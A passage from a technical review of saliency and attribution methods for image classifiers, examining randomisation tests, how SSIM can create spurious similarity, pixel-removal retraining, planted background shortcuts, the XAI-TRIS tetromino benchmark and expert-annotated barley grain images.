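A randomisation test assumes that the right map changes when the weights do. That assumption can fail, most easily when the cascade has reached only the upper layers. Take a network with four pixels and two edge units, whose outputs the top layer weights by $v_1$ and $v_2$:

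$$F(x) = v_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + v_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4).$$

For the input $(0.9, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5)$, the second unit outputs 0. Gradient times input gives $(0.9\,v_1, -0.3\,v_1, 0, 0)$ if the slope of the ReLU at 0 is 0. Changing $v_1$ from 2 to −0.5 reverses the signs and shrinks the scores, but the two maps are identical after taking absolute values and rescaling. The map is still correct for both networks, because only the first pair of inputs affects the output in either. An outline that remains after the upper layers are randomised can thus show that the trained lower layers still respond to that outline.

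Adebayo and colleagues also concede that even a completely random network processes images in a particular way because of its architecture. The task affects how similar two networks' maps look, too. When white digits sit on a black background encoded as 0, every map from a zero baseline has to leave the background empty, so any two networks will appear to agree on most of the picture.

This objection is weaker against the tests that compare classes. If a network scores "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" differently, something in the picture must count differently for the two, and a method that returns nearly the same map for both can't show what it is. The objection also doesn't justify maps that stay the same down to fine detail after randomisation has removed many layers of learned processing from a deep network.

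Nor do the bounds that Binder and colleagues derived for LRP scores explain by themselves why two classes should share a map.

Sixt and colleagues add that insensitivity to later layers may be harmless in some applications. In brain scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease, for example, local low-level features can be enough to predict the disease, and the scans contain little evidence for any competing class.

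### How a similarity measure creates similarity

The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Adebayo and colleagues (2020) computed maps for pictures of clothes from Fashion MNIST, using one network trained on such pictures and others trained on something else, and compared the networks' maps for the same picture.

| | Other network trained on digits: SSIM | Rank correlation | Other network trained on ImageNet: SSIM | Rank correlation |
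|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.57 | −0.002 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 | −0.003 | 0.67 | −0.002 |
| Expected gradients | 0.71 | 0.002 | 0.64 | −0.003 |
| LRP-epsilon | 0.77 | 0.011 | 0.64 | 0.005 |
| Deconvolution | 0.50 | 0.027 | 0.36 | 0.030 |
| LRP combination with flat first layer | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

Integrated Gradients maps from a network trained on digits and one trained on clothes are much the same by SSIM but show no rank correlation. Adebayo and colleagues (2020) take this as a warning against visual inspection, since the maps look alike.

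Some of the SSIM values may not reflect any likeness at all. The index contains a small constant that prevents division by zero. For two unrelated maps that average 0 in each window and have the same variance $s^2$, it reduces to

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{C}{2s^2 + C}.$$

The usual constant for scores between −1 and 1 is $C = 0.0036$. Two unrelated maps then have an SSIM of about 0.15 if the scores in a window typically differ from their average by 0.1, about 0.67 if they differ by 0.03, and about 0.95 if they differ by 0.01. Rescaling a map by its largest score easily leads to such small differences, because one extreme pixel pushes all the other scores towards zero.

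The plain gradient has an SSIM of 0.70 in the first column without any multiplication by the image, so the multiplication can't be the main reason for the 0.69 of Integrated Gradients. In the comparison with the ImageNet network, Integrated Gradients exceeds the gradient by 0.10, so the image may contribute something there. But the SSIM between maps of two different pictures would be a better reference than either.

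In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues calibrated their similarity measures by comparing real maps with random noise, and got values close to 0. Two sparse maps could still look similar by default, and this calibration doesn't rule that out because the noise fills the whole range from −1 to 1 and so has a large variance.

The cosines that Sixt and colleagues computed contain no such constant, so their grouping of the methods is more secure than the SSIM values in these studies. Unrelated non-negative vectors do have a fairly high cosine, about 0.75 when their entries are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but this is still far below 0.99.

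Neither measure shows which property of the image two maps share. To find out, a researcher could correlate the surviving map with the raw image and with a Laplace map, then repeat the comparison after colour inversion. Input multiplication would be the likely cause if the correlation with the raw image explained the map's survival, whereas an explanation based on the correlation with the Laplace map would suggest the architecture or the trained early filters.

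### Retraining without the highest-scoring pixels

Another control tests whether the marked pixels contain information about the class. In the retraining test of Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, researchers remove the highest-scoring pixels from the pictures, train a new network on what is left and measure its accuracy. If they deleted pixels without retraining, the network might fail simply because it was never trained on pictures with holes.

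According to Sixt and colleagues, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did equally badly on this test, and worse than choosing pixels at random. Only Integrated Gradients depends on the network's later layers, so the test doesn't separate methods that depend on those layers from methods that don't.

Images contain a lot of repetition, which may explain part of the poor result. If a method marks a thin outline and the software fills it with grey, the new network still receives a grey outline of the same shape. Removing random pixels leaves no such outline, so a map that marks edges accurately could score worse than chance. A value-sensitive method can have the same problem, since removing all the brightest pixels leaves a silhouette of the bright area. The size of the accuracy loss is therefore a poor guide to whether a method responds to edges or raw values.

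### Birds on blue sky and dogs in bamboo

Researchers know what a network learned from a controlled shortcut because they put the shortcut in the training data. Adebayo and colleagues (2020) placed every bird in their training pictures in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network then distinguished sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy when no animal was present, so it had learned the backgrounds.

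They compared the maps with two masks. One gives all importance to the background and none to the animal. The other is that mask weighted by the map that the same method produces for the background alone.

| | SSIM with the background mask | SSIM with the weighted mask |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Expected gradients | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| LRP-epsilon | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Deconvolution | 0.60 | 0.83 |
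| LRP combination with flat first layer | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Adebayo and colleagues (2020) conclude that the methods can detect this kind of shortcut. The second column supports this only weakly because the weighted mask contains the method's own output. An edge filter would score very well on it, since the edges of a bamboo forest are the same whether or not a dog stands in front. The first column is a fairer test. In it, Integrated Gradients scores 0.10 higher than deconvolution, several times their standard errors of about 0.02, but the column doesn't show how much of either score depends on what the network learned. A network trained on the same animals with mixed backgrounds would have provided the missing comparison.

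The two backgrounds could also have helped to distinguish methods that respond to raw pixel values from those that respond to edges. A clear sky is bright and smooth, while bamboo is full of edges. With a zero baseline and pixel values from 0 to 1, a value-sensitive method should mark the sky more strongly than an edge-sensitive one does. The published scores can't show this difference because they average over birds and dogs.

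In a further test of whether the maps help people, 54 participants judged whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for sale. With Integrated Gradients, the median rating on a five-point scale was 3 both for a sound network and for one that relied on backgrounds. With the plain gradient, the median was 4 for the sound network and 2 for the other. Participants rejected networks with random upper layers, but they based this on the networks' wrong answers and rarely on the maps.

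### Edge filters as competitors on synthetic images

A planted background is large and gives only an imprecise ground truth. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) built pictures in which they knew the informative pixels exactly, and included edge filters among the methods they compared. Each 64-by-64-pixel picture contains one or two *tetrominoes*, shapes made of four blocks as in the game Tetris, on a noisy background. The network has to tell a T from an L, or solve a variation of that problem.

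Two of the four problems are especially relevant here. In one, a single thin shape appears at a random position and rotation. In the other, both shapes appear in every picture, each either lighter or darker than its surroundings, and the class depends on whether the two match. The backgrounds are independent random pixels, smoothed noise that forms soft light and dark patches, or real photographs.

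The comparison included Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, LRP with Captum's default rule and deconvolution, but not LRP-alpha-beta. The competitors without a network were the Laplace filter, the Sobel filter (which responds to slopes instead of changes of slope), random numbers, and the picture itself. One of the measures is the share of all absolute attribution that falls on the informative pixels:

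$$\mathrm{IMA} = \frac{\sum_{i \in F^+} |a_i|}{\sum_i |a_i|}.$$

Here $F^+$ is the set of informative pixels. Dividing this *importance mass accuracy* by the share of the picture that $F^+$ covers would give the same kind of ratio as the RIW. A second measure, based on the *earth mover's distance*, is how far the attribution would have to move across the picture to match the correct map.

On smoothed backgrounds, the Laplace filter beat nearly all attribution methods in both of these problems. The convolutional networks classified these test images perfectly or almost perfectly, so the attribution methods' weaker results can't be due to the networks failing to learn.

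The design of the pictures explains much of the filter's success. Clark, Wilming and Haufe smoothed the noise over a radius of 10 pixels and the shapes over only 1.5. A rough calculation shows what this does to the Laplace filter:

| Part of the picture | Size of the Laplace output relative to the input |
|---|---|
| Independent random pixels | About 4.5 times the typical noise |
| Smoothed noise | About 0.014 times the typical noise |
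| Border of a smoothed shape | Up to about 0.11 times the height of the step |

The filter nearly erases the smooth background and keeps the outlines of the shapes, but it amplifies the noise when the background consists of independent random pixels. When the informative object is also the sharpest thing in the picture, finding it is weak evidence that a method explains the network well. The filter's better score therefore doesn't show that edge detection explains networks well in general. Clark, Wilming and Haufe raise a similar concern about the thin moving shapes, which needed such a strong signal that they stood out more than objects in realistic pictures usually do.

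This result counts against the attribution methods, because they were applied to a network that solved the problem and still put more of their scores in the wrong places than a filter with nine fixed weights. Most methods also did worse when the background noise was smoothed than when its pixels were independent. Clark, Wilming and Haufe attribute this to suppressors, which here are background pixels outside the shape that help the network predict and subtract the background beneath the shape.

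Smoothed backgrounds could also help distinguish value-sensitive from edge-sensitive methods. The picture has large values all over its light and dark patches, whereas its Laplace map is concentrated on the shapes. If deconvolution is mainly edge-sensitive, its scores should be closer than those of Integrated Gradients to the Laplace filter's scores. Clark, Wilming and Haufe describe the methods' performance as relatively homogeneous in most of their settings, which doesn't suggest a large gap. But equal accuracy doesn't imply similar maps, since two maps can be wrong in different ways. Correlating each map directly with the two filters would answer the question better.

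The benchmark also can't reproduce the reversal under colour inversion. Its pixel values run from −1 to 1, so inversion only changes their sign, as with standardised inputs. With a zero baseline, a value-sensitive method therefore marks dark and light shapes equally, which makes such methods look better than they would if black were encoded as 0.

### Diseased grains and expert annotations

Real biological images rarely come with such a clear ground truth. In *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2025) trained a convolutional network to recognise two defects in photographs of barley grains. One was pink fusarium, a fungal infection that turns parts of the grain pink, and the other was skinning, where some of the husk is missing. Experts marked the affected areas by hand, and these annotations served as an approximate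 ground truth.

Tětková and colleagues compared methods including deconvolution and three combinations of LRP rules, one of which used $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and a flat first layer. They found no single ranking that held for all their measures of quality. For many of the measures, averaging the maps from all methods did better than choosing a method at random, and they suggest averaging as a fairly safe choice when there is no time for a full evaluation.

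The two defects would make a good test of whether a method follows raw pixel values or edges. An infected grain often looks pinkish all over, so the correct map would cover an even area with few edges for an edge-sensitive method to mark. For a skinned grain, the experts had to choose between marking the bare patch and marking its border. The same map from an edge-sensitive method would score well against an annotation of the border and badly against one of the patch.

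Tětková and colleagues also discuss how to merge the scores for the three colours, a step that most comparisons do not discuss. Suppose a pixel has the scores $(0.4, -0.3, -0.1)$. Their mean is 0, so the pixel disappears from the map. The largest score is 0.4, and the mean of the absolute values, which Clark and colleagues used in the watermark experiment, is about 0.27. Deconvolution and LRP both give signed scores, so their agreement with an expert's drawing can depend on the merging method as well as the attribution rule.
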